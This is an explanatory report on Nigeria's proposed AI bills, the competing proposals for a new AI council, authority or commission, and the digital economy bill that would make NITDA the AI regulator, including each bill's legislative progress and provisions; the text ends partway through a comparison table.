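# Nigeria's proposed AI commission and AI bills, and the role of NITDA

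## The bills, their sponsors and how far each has gone

As of July 2026, Nigeria had no statute written specifically for artificial intelligence (AI). General laws on data protection, cybercrime, copyright and consumer protection apply to AI systems, and some regulators have issued rules for their own sectors, according to *Nigeria's AI Governance Approach* (Buza and Taha, 2026), a survey published by the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert. Since 2023, members of the National Assembly (the federal Senate and House of Representatives) have introduced a series of bills to regulate AI directly. Most would create a new public council, authority, institute or commission to regulate AI. The National Digital Economy and E-Governance Bill (the digital economy bill) would give that role to an existing agency.

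The National Information Technology Development Agency (NITDA) carries out information technology policy for the Federal Ministry of Communications, Innovation and Digital Economy. It already runs the government's centre for AI and robotics and vets federal institutions' larger purchases of AI systems. A dispute over its role arose because lawmakers have pursued two approaches at once. Adaramola, in *Nigeria moves toward comprehensive AI regulation*, interprets the digital economy bill as making NITDA the central authority over AI in both government and business. Several of the other bills would give much of the same authority to a separate regulator.

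### How a bill becomes law

A bill needs three readings in each chamber. At first reading, it is formally introduced without debate. Its short title appears on the order paper, the chamber's printed agenda, with its sponsor's name and a serial number (HB for House bills, SB for Senate bills). At second reading, the sponsor presents the bill's general principles and members debate them. If they approve the bill, it goes to a committee, which may hold a public hearing and propose changes. The committee then reports to the full chamber, which holds its final vote at third reading.

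The other chamber must also agree, a step known as concurrence. If the two chambers pass different versions, a conference committee of members from both works out a single text. The Senate's *Order Paper* (2025) for 25 February, for example, lists five bills for first reading, three for second reading, one House bill for concurrence, and a conference committee's report on maize exports. Under section 58 of the 1999 constitution, once the chambers agree on a text, the President has 30 days to give or withhold assent, and a two-thirds majority in each chamber can override a refusal.

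A first reading is weak evidence that a bill will advance. The House of Representatives' progress chart, *Bills*, had reached HB 815 by 1 November 2023, less than five months after the chamber first sat. Deputy Speaker Benjamin Okezie Kalu had his name on at least 18 of the bills read on 12 October 2023, including an AI bill.

Committees are the next place where bills stall. The House's standing orders give a committee 30 days to deal with a bill and discharge it after 60, unless the House grants an extension of up to 15 days. In practice, bills can wait longer. The House's *Order Paper* (2025) for 23 October carried a motion to take twelve overdue bills away from their committees, including one that had been waiting since July 2024.

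Any member may sponsor a bill, and individual members sponsored all the AI-specific bills. A government bill starts in a ministry or the presidency and must pass through the same readings, but it differs in its drafting and in the backing it gets from the leaders who arrange the chamber's business. The House chart lists the sponsor of a supplementary budget of October 2023 as "Executive"; that bill went to committee on the day it was introduced. In the Senate, government bills often go under the name of the Senate Leader, Opeyemi Bamidele. The Senate's *Bills Progression Chart* (2025) lists under his name the four tax bills that President Bola Tinubu sent to the Assembly in 2024, which had their first reading on 30 October 2024 and passed third reading on 7 and 8 May 2025.

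The digital economy bill falls somewhere between the two kinds. The communications ministry proposed it, according to THISDAY's *National Digital Economy and e-Governance Act 2026 Ready in Weeks* (2026), but its Senate sponsor is Shuaib Afolabi Salisu, who chairs the committee responsible for information technology. Despite the ministry's support, the bill waited a year between first and second reading, about twice as long as the tax bills took to pass the Senate.

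The current Assembly, the 10th, ends in June 2027, and unfinished bills ordinarily lapse when an Assembly ends. As exceptions, the House's standing orders let a new House take up an old bill without starting afresh if a committee had already presented its report, if one chamber had passed the bill and the other had not yet decided, or if the bill went to the President and received no answer. In October 2025 a member used the last exception to ask the House to reconsider two bills from the previous Assembly, one on treaties and one on the National Orientation Agency. A bill that has had only its first reading falls under none of the exceptions, so someone would have to introduce it again.

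### The bills before the 10th Assembly

The Artificial Intelligence and Robotics Research Regulatory Agency Bill of 2021 was the forerunner of the current bills, but, as Adaramola notes, it did not pass. None of them carries its number. The table lists the eight bills most relevant to who should regulate AI.

| Bill | Short title | Sponsor | First reading | Body proposed | Latest confirmed stage |
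|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HB 143 | National Institute for Artificial Intelligence and Robotic Studies, Somolu, Lagos State | Ademorin Kuye | 18 July 2023 | An institute in Lagos | Merged into the consolidated House bill |
| HB 601 | National Artificial Intelligence and Robotic Sciences (Establishment) Bill, 2023 | Ibrahim Ayokunle Isiaka and Benjamin Okezie Kalu | 12 October 2023 | A body for AI and robotic sciences, its form not clear from the title | Merged into the consolidated House bill |
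| HB 942 (the council bill) | Control of Usage of Artificial Intelligence Technology in Nigeria Bill, 2023 | Sada Soli | 22 November 2023 | National Artificial Intelligence Council | Stepped down at second reading in 2024, then merged into the consolidated House bill |
| HB 1810 (the authority bill) | National Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Authority Bill, 2024 | Not named by Buza and Taha | October 2024 | National Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Authority | Merged into the consolidated House bill |
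| SB 498 (the digital economy bill) | National Digital Economy and E-Governance Bill, 2024 | Shuaib Afolabi Salisu | 4 July 2024 | None; the role goes to NITDA | Senate second reading, 8 July 2025; later progress disputed |
| SB 731 (the commission bill) | National Artificial Intelligence Commission (Establishment) Bill, 2025 | Jimoh Ibrahim | 25 February 2025 | National Artificial Intelligence Commission | First reading |
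| HB 2243 | National Institute of Artificial Intelligence and Robotic Studies (Establishment) Bill, 2025 | Muktar Zakari Chawai | 7 May 2025 (scheduled) | An institute | Listed for first reading |
| HB 2567 (the 2025 House AI bill) | Nigerian Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2025 | Ahmed Munir | 23 October 2025 | None named by Buza and Taha | First reading |

The House's chart confirms the dates for HBs 143 and 601 but ends three weeks before HB 942's first reading. The sponsor, proposed council and first-reading date for HB 942 come from iAfrica, a news site. Digital Policy Alert's *Control of Usage of Artificial Intelligence Technology in Nigeria Bill (HB 942)* gives the same date.

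An order paper lists the business a chamber plans for the day, so it is weaker evidence than a record of what the chamber did. The Senate's order paper scheduled the first reading of SB 731 for 25 February 2025, and the Senate's later chart confirms that it took place. Buza and Taha confirm that HB 2567 came before the House in October 2025. The evidence for HB 2243 is weaker. The House's *Order Paper* (2025) for 7 May lists it first among the bills for presentation, which shows only that Chawai had submitted it and that the House planned to read it that day.

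The Senate's chart, which runs to July 2025, lists no stage after first reading for the commission bill. A year later, Buza and Taha still counted it among the pending proposals and reported no further step.

Several related bills are missing from the table because they would not decide who regulates AI, or because their titles do not make clear whether they would. SB 763, from Senator Adeyemi Raphael Adaramodu, would set up an Artificial Intelligence Academy for training at Omuo-Ekiti in Ekiti State. It had its first reading on 27 May 2025. Two other Senate bills, SB 637 from Tony Nwoye and SB 517 from Ipalibo Harry Banigo, would amend the Act under which NITDA operates, but it is unclear from their short titles whether they concern AI. They had their first readings in October and November 2024 and had gone no further by July 2025.

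### The stepping-down of Soli's bill and the merger

Of the House's AI bills, Soli's came closest to a full debate. It reached second reading in 2024. The Guardian Nigeria's *Reps step down bill on Artificial Intelligence regulation* reports that Soli, who represents Jibia/Kaita in Katsina State, told the House that Nigeria needed a legal framework to help people adopt AI while limiting its risks. He spoke of its uses in health, security and the economy, and said a responsible government should coordinate and regulate the technology.

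Ibrahim Isiaka then pointed out that the House had three bills on AI before it and asked for them to be merged into one text to avoid confusion. Deputy Speaker Kalu backed him, and said that deciding whether to merge them was the duty of "the rules and business", meaning the committee that arranges the House's agenda, and not a matter for the sponsors. A third member, Ahmed Usman Jaha, cited a standing order and argued that separate debates would waste the House's time. Speaker Tajudeen Abbas suggested stepping the bill down, which takes it off the day's business without a vote against it, and Soli agreed.

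Isiaka and Kalu had an interest in the outcome because they jointly sponsored HB 601. That does not make the request improper, since four overlapping bills are a problem for a legislature and the House routinely consolidates bills. Its chart has several examples from 2023, including bills on the armed forces and a peace corps. But the effect was to stop the only AI bill that had reached a second-reading debate and merge it into a text that included their own bill.

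Sources give different dates for the merger. Digital Policy Alert's *Consolidated Artificial Intelligence Bill (HBs. 143, 601, 942, and 1810)* says the combined bill was introduced on 31 October 2024. Adaramola says the bills were consolidated in December 2024 for second reading. The two accounts may describe different events. Buza and Taha, writing for Digital Policy Alert, say HB 1810 consolidates the four proposals and was introduced in October 2024. If so, 31 October is probably the date of HB 1810's first reading, which Digital Policy Alert has applied to the merged text.

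December is then the more likely month for the merger, because the House would ordinarily introduce HB 1810 before combining it with older bills. Two bills with nearby numbers, HB 1798 and HB 1803, went to committee on 11 December 2024, so bills from that batch were going through second reading around then. This is an inference, which the House's official minutes, called votes and proceedings, would confirm or refute.

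The same reasoning gives a rough date for the debate on Soli's bill. The Guardian Nigeria reported that the House stepped the bill down so that it could be merged with three others. If those were HBs 143, 601 and 1810, the debate cannot have taken place before October 2024. Adaramola also wrongly describes the House as consolidating bills introduced "between 2021 and 2024"; the oldest of the four, HB 143, dates from July 2023.

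According to its title, the merged text would establish a "National Institute for Artificial Intelligence and Robotic Studies Sciences Regulation Commission", which seems to combine the names of several bodies. The title alone does not show whether the House intended a teaching institute, a regulatory commission, or both.

Little seems to have happened since the merger. Digital Policy Alert's page for the merged text, *Bill for an Act to Provide for Establishment of the National Institute*, lists it as "under deliberation", with the latest event dated 31 October 2024. Neither the tracker nor Adaramola reports a completed second reading. Members continued to introduce new bills. Chawai's HB 2243 of May 2025 has almost the same name as Kuye's HB 143, one of the bills the House had already merged, and Munir's HB 2567 followed in October 2025.

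### Conflicting reports on the digital economy bill

The digital economy bill has gone further than any of the AI-specific bills, though sources differ on how far. In July 2026 Senator Salisu told an AI summit in Lagos that it had passed its first and second readings and was "in the third reading". He expected it to go to the President and become law within weeks, THISDAY reported. In their survey, published a month later, Buza and Taha report that the bill passed first reading in both chambers in July 2024 and mention nothing after that.

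The official record supports Salisu on the second reading. The Senate's chart shows that the bill passed it on 8 July 2025 and went to the committee on information and communication technology, which had four weeks to report. Buza and Taha describe their survey as current to July 2026, but it was more than a year out of date on the Senate's proceedings, so it is not evidence that the bill had stalled at first reading.

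Salisu is the only source for the claim about third reading. As the bill's sponsor and chairman of the committee handling it, he was well placed to know, but he also had reason to be hopeful. The Senate's chart is blank for the committee's report and for third reading, but it stops in July 2025, so it cannot disprove his claim. The National Assembly's online bill tracker doesn't help either, because its entry for a later text, *National Digital Economy and E-Governance Bill, 2025* (2025), lists Salisu as sponsor but has "Not Available" for every reading.

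That second text fits Salisu's account. He said he had amended the bill in 2024, 2025 and 2026, the last time to bring it into line with the United Nations Convention against Cybercrime. If the bill was still changing in 2026, it might well have reached the Senate floor only that summer. THISDAY did not report a final vote, so "in the third reading" could also mean that the final vote was still to come.

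Salisu's timetable also left out the House. A third reading would complete the Senate's work, but Buza and Taha report only a first reading in the House, in July 2024. Unless the House had taken further steps that they missed, it still had to pass the bill or concur in the Senate's version before the bill could go to the President. The furthest stage confirmed in the record is a second reading in the Senate. If senators pass the bill and send it to the House before June 2027, the House's standing orders would let the next House take it up without starting again, which they would not allow for a bill that had only had a first reading.

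## The case for a new AI regulator: the council, authority and commission bills

The sponsors of the AI bills share the view that AI brings large benefits but that Nigeria needs a law to limit its misuse. In October 2023, a few weeks before the House introduced Soli's council bill, Speaker Tajudeen Abbas told a convocation ceremony in Abuja that AI and robotics had immense benefits but that Nigeria had to check their misuse and abuse, according to a statement from his office, *Why FG should regulate AI, other emerging technologies* (2023). He also said he would soon sponsor a bill on emerging technologies, though none of the House's main AI bills carries his name.

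The explanatory memoranda to the Nigerian National Assembly's bills, which are short official statements of purpose, give slightly different reasons. The memorandum to Soli's *A Bill for an Act to Ensure Proper Control of Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) lists the aims of providing for the application of AI in Nigeria, ensuring ethical practices, and harmonising the legal rules on AI transactions between countries. The memorandum to Akin Rotimi's *A Bill for an Act to Regulate the Development, Deployment, and Use* (2024) lists economic growth alongside safety and the protection of individual rights. The memorandum to Ahmed Munir's *A Bill for an Act to Provide for the Governance, Regulation, Development* (2025) gives most weight to the fundamental rights in the constitution, which include privacy, fair hearing and freedom from discrimination.

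These arguments support a law more than a new agency, because an existing agency could enforce the same duties, as the digital economy bill proposes. A separate body needs further justification, such as independence from the ministry that promotes AI, specialist staff, or a single place for people to take complaints. The sponsors do not argue for any of these in their memoranda.

Other African countries have made similar proposals. Kenya's AI Bill, as Buza and Taha describe it, would create an Office of the AI Commissioner. Rwanda's cabinet has approved a National AI Agency, and South Africa's AI policy, which the government later withdrew, proposed a commission, an ethics board and a regulatory authority. Ghana's draft bill would instead put an AI division inside a new agency for emerging technologies. Most of these bodies have not been set up, so they offer little evidence on whether a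 separate regulator works better.

### The National AI Strategy's "independent" regulator

The most explicit call for an independent regulator comes from the Federal Ministry of Communication, Innovation and Digital Economy, which also proposed the digital economy bill. In August 2024, after a four-day workshop with more than 120 participants, the ministry issued a draft *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2024*. The draft recommends an "AI Governance Regulatory Body", an "independent body" that "will oversee the implementation of the National AI Principles". The body would also ensure compliance with ethical standards, mediate disputes, and review how organisations use AI.

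The ministry's reason for regulating is partly economic. The draft argues that if Nigerians see AI as discriminatory or untrustworthy, they will reject it and the country will lose the benefits. It rates six risks to the strategy's success and classes only public distrust over bias and privacy violations as "extreme". Its remedies include clear and transparent regulatory frameworks.

The draft is vague about the regulator. It calls the regulator an independent body and, immediately afterwards, a "cross-functional AI governance group", which sounds more like a committee of officials from several departments. It does not specify whether the body should be independent of ministers, the AI industry, or both. The implementation chapter has headings for governance structure and funding but no text beneath them, and the conclusion describes this part of the strategy as "potential future considerations".

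The final strategy, which the ministry published in September 2025, seems to have kept the word "independent". *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy (NAIS)* (2026), an entry in the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's (OECD) database of national AI policies, lists "an independent AI Governance Regulatory Body" in its summary. Nigeria's own contact point submitted the entry and an OECD analyst later updated it, so it is good evidence that the proposal is still in the strategy, but it does not quote the clause or list the regulator's tasks.

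The ministry has endorsed an independent regulator in its strategy while backing a bill that would give the role to NITDA, an agency it supervises. These positions are compatible if "independent" means independent of the companies that sell AI, but not if it means independent of ministers. The ministry acknowledged help from NITDA, among other organisations, in the draft strategy, so the agency at least contributed to a document that recommended a different regulator.

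### The council bill: registration and approval

Buza and Taha note that the full texts of the AI bills are not public, so most of what is known about their provisions comes from summaries. The fullest account of Soli's council bill (HB 942) is *Nigeria's AI bill proposes mandatory registration and licensing for developers and users*, an article on the technology news site TechCabal. It describes the bill as Soli introduced it in 2023, before the House merged it with three others.

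The bill would create a National Artificial Intelligence Council to control, supervise and approve all AI-related activity in the country. The council would issue guidelines, set technical and ethical standards, carry out audits and punish violations. TechCabal reports that the bill defines an AI system as any software, hardware or hybrid that uses AI techniques to perform tasks with varying levels of autonomy.

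TechCabal warns that this definition could cover basic automation software, and the reported wording supports that concern. "Varying levels of autonomy" excludes very little, because a low level still counts. Only the phrase "AI techniques" could narrow the definition, and if the bill leaves that phrase undefined, officials could apply it to a spam filter or to a payroll program that flags unusual claims. The breadth matters because meeting the definition is enough to trigger registration, even for simple systems.

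Individuals and organisations that develop, import, distribute or use AI systems in Nigeria would have to register with the council and get its approval before deploying or operating a system. Those who failed to do so could face fines, suspension or the forced shutdown of their product.

TechCabal nevertheless says that someone who uses a public tool such as ChatGPT or Claude for study, work or communication "would likely not need to register". The clause as reported doesn't appear to support that reading, because it covers anyone who "uses" an AI system and TechCabal cites no exemption for personal use. The article's headline also refers to "developers and users".

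Still, there are reasons to think Soli intended the narrower reading. The applicant must get approval before "deploying or operating" a system, and a student who types questions into a chatbot does neither in the usual sense. No council could process an application from every Nigerian with a smartphone. Soli also had a good reason to mention users, because banks that buy credit-scoring systems and hospitals that buy diagnostic software are users.

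It is less clear whether the registration requirement covers people who fall between the student and the bank, such as a shopkeeper whose chatbot answers customers or a teacher who marks essays with one. According to TechCabal, the requirement excludes ordinary work but covers the integration of AI into commercial services, and the shopkeeper does both. Unless the bill contains an exemption that TechCabal did not report, the council would decide who had to register. An express exemption for personal and low-risk use would settle the question.

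### The burden on small firms

TechCabal compares the scheme to licensing in telecommunications and financial services, and raises the concern that slow approvals would deter startups that lack the resources to get through them. A telecoms regulator deals with a limited number of operators, most with legal departments, but a single programmer can build an AI product in a few days and change it every week. TechCabal does not report whether each change would need new approval.

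Licensing is also an uncommon way to regulate AI. Digital Policy Alert had recorded 2,017 AI policy measures worldwide by July 2026. Buza and Taha count 102 of these, about one in twenty, that concern authorisation, registration or licensing, and 759 that concern design and testing standards. The licensing rules they describe in other countries are narrower than Soli's. China requires providers to register specified AI systems before deployment, and a Moroccan bill would require authorisation for AI in critical infrastructure.

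TechCabal contrasts Nigeria's emphasis on control with the more supportive approach of Kenya, Egypt and Mauritius. The contrast with Kenya has since weakened, because the Kenyan AI Bill of February 2026 would also regulate AI providers, deployers and users, and require risk and human rights impact assessments. The remaining difference is that Soli's bill would make prior approval the general rule.

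Supporters of the bill could answer that registration would give the government a list of who is using AI and for what, which it now lacks. A regulator cannot audit systems it doesn't know about. But requiring firms only to notify the council would produce the same list without making them wait for permission, and the council could still require prior approval for the most dangerous uses.

### Risk classes and duties for high-risk systems

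The council bill would rank AI systems from low to high risk, with the high-risk group including systems used in health care, finance, public services and national security. Developers of high-risk systems would have to assess their impact, disclose their data sources and algorithm designs, and undergo regular compliance reviews. According to TechCabal, these duties would be in addition to registration, which would also be required for low-risk systems.

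The disclosure duty could be hard for Nigerian startups to meet. Many AI products are local applications built on a foreign company's large model, and the startup usually has no access to that model's training data or internal design. Under a strict reading, the startup would be responsible for information that only its supplier holds. The bill could avoid this by dividing the duty between the company that makes a model and the company that builds on it, but TechCabal reports no such division.

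Other duties would apply more widely. All AI systems would have to be safe, fair and non-discriminatory. Developers and deployers would have to comply with the Nigeria Data Protection Act 2023 and keep records of design, data and use for the council to inspect. People significantly affected by a system's decisions, as in credit scoring, hiring or law enforcement, would have to be told that they are dealing with AI and given access to an explanation or a way to contest the result. These provisions serve the sponsors' stated aims most directly, and none of them depends on the licensing scheme.

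### Foreign systems, complaints and the power to block

A company that develops AI abroad and offers it in Nigeria would face the same registration and approval requirements as a local one. The council could restrict or ban a foreign platform that failed to meet local standards, or that the council considered a threat to national security or the public interest. These rules would matter most for companies that offer chatbots and other AI tools to Nigerians but have no office in the country.

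People harmed by an AI decision could complain directly to the council, though the bill does not specify the channels. The council would have to investigate and could, where appropriate, compel the operator to pay compensation or correct the fault. It could also suspend or withdraw approvals, impose penalties, and take systems offline or block them. The same body would write the standards, grant the licences, investigate complaints and decide the penalties.

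TechCabal sees a risk of censorship, especially if the council can suspend systems it deems "contrary to national interest". Officials could use this power against foreign platforms or online tools and justify it on broad security grounds. How serious the risk is depends on the exact wording, which TechCabal gives as "national interest" in one place and as national security or the public interest in another. All three terms are loose, but "national interest" is the loosest, since a government can claim that almost anything it dislikes is against the national interest.

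Nigerian law already allows blocking on narrower grounds. Buza and Taha explain that the Copyright Act 2022 lets the Nigerian Copyright Commission block websites that infringe copyright. A court could test whether a site infringed copyright much more easily than whether a chatbot harmed the national interest. TechCabal mentions no requirement for a court order and no right of appeal against a ban. If the bill has neither, the censorship objection is the most serious of the three main criticisms, because a company can absorb the cost of paperwork more easily than its users can get around a block.

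### The authority bill: audits and penalties

The record of Rotimi's 2024 bill has no House number, but the bill is almost certainly HB 1810, the only one of the four bills merged into the House text that dates from 2024. The merged text's long title, as listed by Digital Policy Alert, combines phrases from the four bills. The institute for robotic studies comes from HB 143, and the "proper control of usage" of AI comes from HB 942. Another phrase, about regulating the "development, deployment, and use" of AI, matches the title of Rotimi's bill.

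The bill's main provision is a National Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Authority (NAIRA). The best description is in *As Reps process AI regulation legislation* (Eboesomi, 2024), an article for OrderPaper, a website that covers the National Assembly. The authority would assess the risks of AI systems and audit them regularly against national and international ethical standards. Individuals and organisations could complain to it if they believed an AI system had violated their rights. It could fine those who broke its standards, suspend their operations, or take other measures it considered appropriate.

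Eboesomi does not mention registration or a licence. If the article covers all the main provisions, the authority bill addresses much of the criticism of Soli's bill, because developers could release a product without permission and be held accountable for it afterwards. That would be less of a burden on small firms, but it would also let some harm happen before the regulator acted.

The bill has weaknesses. According to Eboesomi, it would require AI systems to use anonymised data, but a system that scores loan applicants or reads a patient's scans has to link the data to a specific person. The power to take "other measures" is open-ended, so firms have little idea how a breach might be punished. The authority would also award grants, scholarships and incentives for AI research while auditing the same industry. It might be lenient with companies it had funded, since their failure would reflect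 badly on its choices.

It is unclear how much of either bill survives in the merged text. Buza and Taha list four aims for it: to establish an institute, to harmonise legal frameworks across borders, to create the authority as a central body for enforcing AI policies and standards, and to contribute to centralised AI regulation. The second repeats an aim from Soli's memorandum, but his registration scheme is not on the list.

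HB 601, from Isiaka and Kalu, appears to have added little to the other bills. Digital Policy Alert's *National Artificial Intelligence and Robotic Sciences (Establishment) Bill (HB 601) was introduced* summarizes it as covering a regulatory framework for AI and robotics, ethical standards, and support for research. The public record contains only the titles of HB 143 and the similarly named HB 2243 of 2025. Both titles refer to an institute for AI and robotic studies, but neither shows that the institute would regulate anyone.

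### The commission bill and the 2025 House AI bill

Much less is public about Senator Jimoh Ibrahim's commission bill (SB 731), although its title refers most directly to a new regulator. Digital Policy Alert's *National Artificial Intelligence Commission (Establishment) Bill, 2025 (SB731) was introduced* mentions a regulatory body to govern the responsible application and deployment of AI. Buza and Taha call it a "standalone" regulator, and Adaramola says it would oversee AI development. None of these sources reports any licensing rules, penalties or duties for developers.

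Munir's bill (HB 2567) would instead set rules for the development, deployment and governance of AI. Buza and Taha discuss it under regulatory requirements, separately from the bills that create institutions, and don't name a body that would enforce it. Either a new commission or NITDA could enforce such an Act, so a member could support the bill's emphasis on constitutional rights without taking a side on who should regulate AI.

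### Composition, funding and independence

The table compares the council, authority and commission with the regulator in the ministry's strategy. "Not public" means no published summary covers the point.

| Feature | Council (HB 942) | Authority (HB 1810) | Commission (SB 731) | Strategy's regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before use | Required | None reported | Not public | None mentioned |
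| Audits | Yes | Yes, regularly | Not public | None mentioned, but would review uses of AI |
| Complaints | Investigates and can compel compensation | Handles complaints from people and organisations | Not public | Mediates disputes |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension, blocking | Fines, suspension, other measures | Not public | Not specified |
| Members and appointments | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not specified |
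| Funding | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not specified |
| Independence | No stated link to an existing agency | Not public | "Standalone" | "Independent" |

The missing details would determine whether any of these bodies could resist pressure from ministers or companies. A regulator's name is a poor guide to its independence, which depends on who appoints its leaders, who can dismiss them and where its money comes from. Egypt also has a national council for AI, but it operates under the cabinet and the communications minister chairs it, as Buza and Taha note. On Nigeria's council bill, TechCabal reports only that the text does not state whether the council would sit under an existing institution such as NITDA.

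Money may be the hardest of these to secure. ITEdgeNews' *The Draft National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Strategy*, a commentary on the draft strategy, objects that the government wants another regulator while the Nigeria Data Protection Commission (NDPC) is "cash-starved". Section 19 of the Data Protection Act provides for the communications ministry and other agencies to fund the NDPC, but according to the commentary they had yet to do so. The commentary does not oppose an AI regulator in principle, but doubts that the government can justify the extra expense.

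That objection applies to all three proposed bodies, since each would need auditors and technical staff whom private companies also want to hire. It is also why the funding clauses deserve close reading if the texts become public. The NDPC's Act already had a funding provision, so a similar clause would not be enough to protect an AI commission unless the money reached it without a ministry's approval.

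## The case for NITDA as the AI regulator: its present powers and the digital economy bill

A new AI commission would have to find staff and money, but NITDA already has a founding law, a governing board and a fund. The National Assembly's *National Information Technology Development Agency Act* (2007) financed the fund partly by levying 1% of the pre-tax profits of larger telecoms, internet, pension, banking and insurance companies. The digital economy bill would give the agency powers over AI that it does not have under the 2007 Act.

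### What the 2007 Act allows

The Act doesn't mention AI. Section 6 requires NITDA to create a framework for, among other things, the "regulation of information technology practices, activities and systems in Nigeria". Section 34 defines information technology as "all forms of technology used to create, store, exchange and use information". Chatbots and credit-scoring models use information, so AI falls within the definition on any ordinary reading.

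NITDA takes a broad view of this mandate. In a profile on the Premium Times website, it says its role is to "develop, regulate and advise on" information technology, and calls itself the clearing house for all IT projects in the country. The profile doesn't discuss AI, but NITDA has since drafted a code of practice for AI, which suggests it considers the technology part of its job.

The Act is weaker on enforcement. Under section 17, anyone who fails to comply with NITDA's guidelines and standards commits an offence. A first offence carries a fine of ₦200,000 (about $140 at the November 2025 exchange rate), a year in prison, or both. Repeat offenders face a fine of ₦500,000 or three years in prison. A chief executive can be personally liable for a company's offence, but NITDA needs a court conviction before anyone is fined. The Act gives NITDA no express power to inspect an AI system, suspend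 it, or order compensation for the people it harms.

### Binding rules and guidance

NITDA's strongest power over AI applies to the government's own projects. Public institutions must get NITDA's clearance for IT projects, as Glory Chidera Madueke explains in allAfrica's *Nigeria Is Building an AI Economy* (2026). The process is partly meant to improve security, transparency and accountability. It covers an AI system that a ministry buys, but not one that a bank or a startup builds for its own customers.

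The 2007 Act has no clause on project clearance, so the requirement must rest on NITDA's general powers or on instructions from elsewhere in government. The digital economy bill would give the requirement a clear legal basis. Under section 47 of the 2025 text, a public body would need NITDA's approval before starting any digital project above a size that NITDA would set in consultation with the Bureau of Public Procurement.

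The AI code of practice was still a draft in October 2026, according to *Nigeria's AI Ambitions Vs. the Regulatory Void* (Adetokunbo Abiola, allAfrica, 2026), so it is not yet binding. The same month, NITDA issued a non-binding warning to organisations not to share sensitive data with public AI tools. NITDA could try to make the code binding by issuing it as a guideline under the Act, since breaching a guideline is an offence. A company that objected could then ask a court to decide whether NITDA's general power to regulate information technology lets it impose detailed duties on AI developers.

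### Earlier attempts to widen the Act

NITDA has sought a new founding law before. In August 2021, IT Pulse's *12 points to note in NITDA Act 2017 when enacted* reported that the agency was working to have the Act repealed and re-enacted, partly because the national IT policy of 2000 was out of date. That policy aimed to make Nigeria capable in information technology by 2005, and the government had since replaced it with a digital economy strategy.

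The attempt had not succeeded by 2025, since that year's digital economy bill still relies on the 2007 Act to define NITDA's board and part of its mandate. The two Senate bills to amend the Act had made little progress by then.

The digital economy bill instead leaves the 2007 Act in place and adds new powers alongside it. This spares lawmakers a dispute over how NITDA is set up, but it would also keep the current rules on who appoints and dismisses the agency's leaders.

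### Who the bill's AI rules would cover

The latest published text of the digital economy bill, a 2025 version on the National Assembly's website, has a chapter on AI and other emerging technologies. The chapter assigns AI regulation to "the Regulatory Agency", which section 83 defines as NITDA. Press reports that call NITDA the regulator under the bill are therefore correct.

Most of the duties fall on "artificial intelligence agents", meaning people or organisations, including foreign companies and public institutions, that develop, deploy, sell or operate an AI system for use in Nigeria. This differs from the usual meaning in computing, a program that carries out tasks by itself. The definition of an AI system is about as broad as the one in Soli's council bill, and covers statistical and optimisation methods as well as chatbots. The breadth causes fewer problems here, because nobody would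 have to register a system or get approval merely because it met the definition.

Section 63 requires anyone who develops, deploys or uses AI to ensure that the system is fair, explainable, safe and subject to human oversight. A student who uses a chatbot cannot ensure any of this, but NITDA could make enforcement orders only against AI agents, so an ordinary user seems to face no penalty. NITDA could also amend or expand these principles by regulation, without going back to the National Assembly.

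Section 64 would also require AI agents to manage risks, keep records that an auditor could follow, look for discriminatory results, and tell affected people what a system does and who is responsible for it. These duties would depend on the system's risk and on the agent's "technical and economic capacity". That wording should help small firms, though it gives them little certainty about how much they must do to comply.

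### Risk categories and impact assessments

The 2025 text does not list categories of AI system. Section 65 lets NITDA create them by regulation, with the minister's approval, after considering factors such as how likely and severe the harm is, whether it is reversible, and whether it affects vulnerable groups. Because the section uses the word "may", NITDA could also leave AI unclassified.

Several press reports attribute provisions to the bill that are not in its 2025 text. Techpoint Africa reports that the bill names credit scoring, hiring tools and medical diagnostics as high-risk. iAfrica reports that developers would need a licence or registration before deployment, and that systems in finance and public administration would face mandatory annual audits. The text does mention licences for firms leaving a test scheme, but only where other law requires them. NITDA could introduce registration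 later through its power to make regulations, so the reports may describe what the agency is expected to do.

The bill sets no annual deadline for developers to assess their AI systems, although ITWeb Africa's *Nigeria plans to introduce AI regulations* says developers of high-risk systems would have to submit an assessment every year. Developers would have to assess their systems in proportion to the risk, and NITDA could demand an assessment or audit. The bill also provides for an "annual system impact assessment report", which the minister would publish on NITDA's recommendation. It would cover compliance and the effects of AI across different sectors.

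### Supervised testing

NITDA would have to set up regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test a product under supervision with some rules relaxed. Priority would go to Nigerian startups and smaller firms, developers of local technology, and projects that help underserved groups or address problems in areas such as health care and farming.

A company in a sandbox could receive "regulatory flexibility status", a temporary exemption from specified rules. It would still have to meet basic obligations on safety, data protection, consumer rights and national security, and report regularly to NITDA. When the test ended, it would have to comply in full, apply for any authorisation it needed, or stop. NITDA could accept good test results as evidence of compliance.

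This could answer part of the complaint that regulation would crush small firms. Its value depends on how many companies NITDA can supervise at once and whether other regulators agree to relax their own rules, and the bill doesn't settle either question.

### Enforcement and fines

NITDA could demand documents, inspect systems, order audits and suspend activities that pose "imminent or serious risks". The power to suspend would let it act before anyone suffered harm. This power is narrower than the council bill's reported power to ban systems on grounds of national interest, because NITDA would have to identify a risk from the system.

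After an investigation, NITDA could order an AI agent to correct a violation, compensate the people affected, account for its profits from the violation, or pay a penalty. The maximum penalty is the higher of ₦10 million and 2% of the agent's gross revenue from Nigeria in the previous financial year. Press reports usually shorten this to "up to ₦10 million or 2%", which omits that the higher amount is the cap.

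The two figures are equal at a Nigerian revenue of ₦500 million. A company that earned ₦50 billion in Nigeria could face a penalty of ₦1 billion, so ₦10 million is not the maximum for a large foreign platform. A startup with revenue of ₦20 million could face a penalty of ₦10 million, which is half its revenue. The duty to consider a firm's economic capacity applies to the firm's obligations under section 64, and the penalty clause does not repeat it.

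The bill gives no right of appeal against an enforcement order. A company could still challenge an order in court under general law, but the bill provides no specialist tribunal and sets no deadline. Firms in a sandbox would have more protection, because NITDA would have to give written reasons for withdrawing their exemption and let them respond.

### Changes between 2024 and 2026

The first draft, the Federal Ministry of Communications, Innovation and Digital Economy's *National Digital Economy and E-Governance Bill, 2024* (2024), contained almost nothing on AI. It required public institutions to follow NITDA's regulations when using AI, and required NITDA to make rules on new technologies.

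| Subject | 2024 draft | 2025 text | 2026 version, as Salisu described it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | NITDA | NITDA | Not stated |
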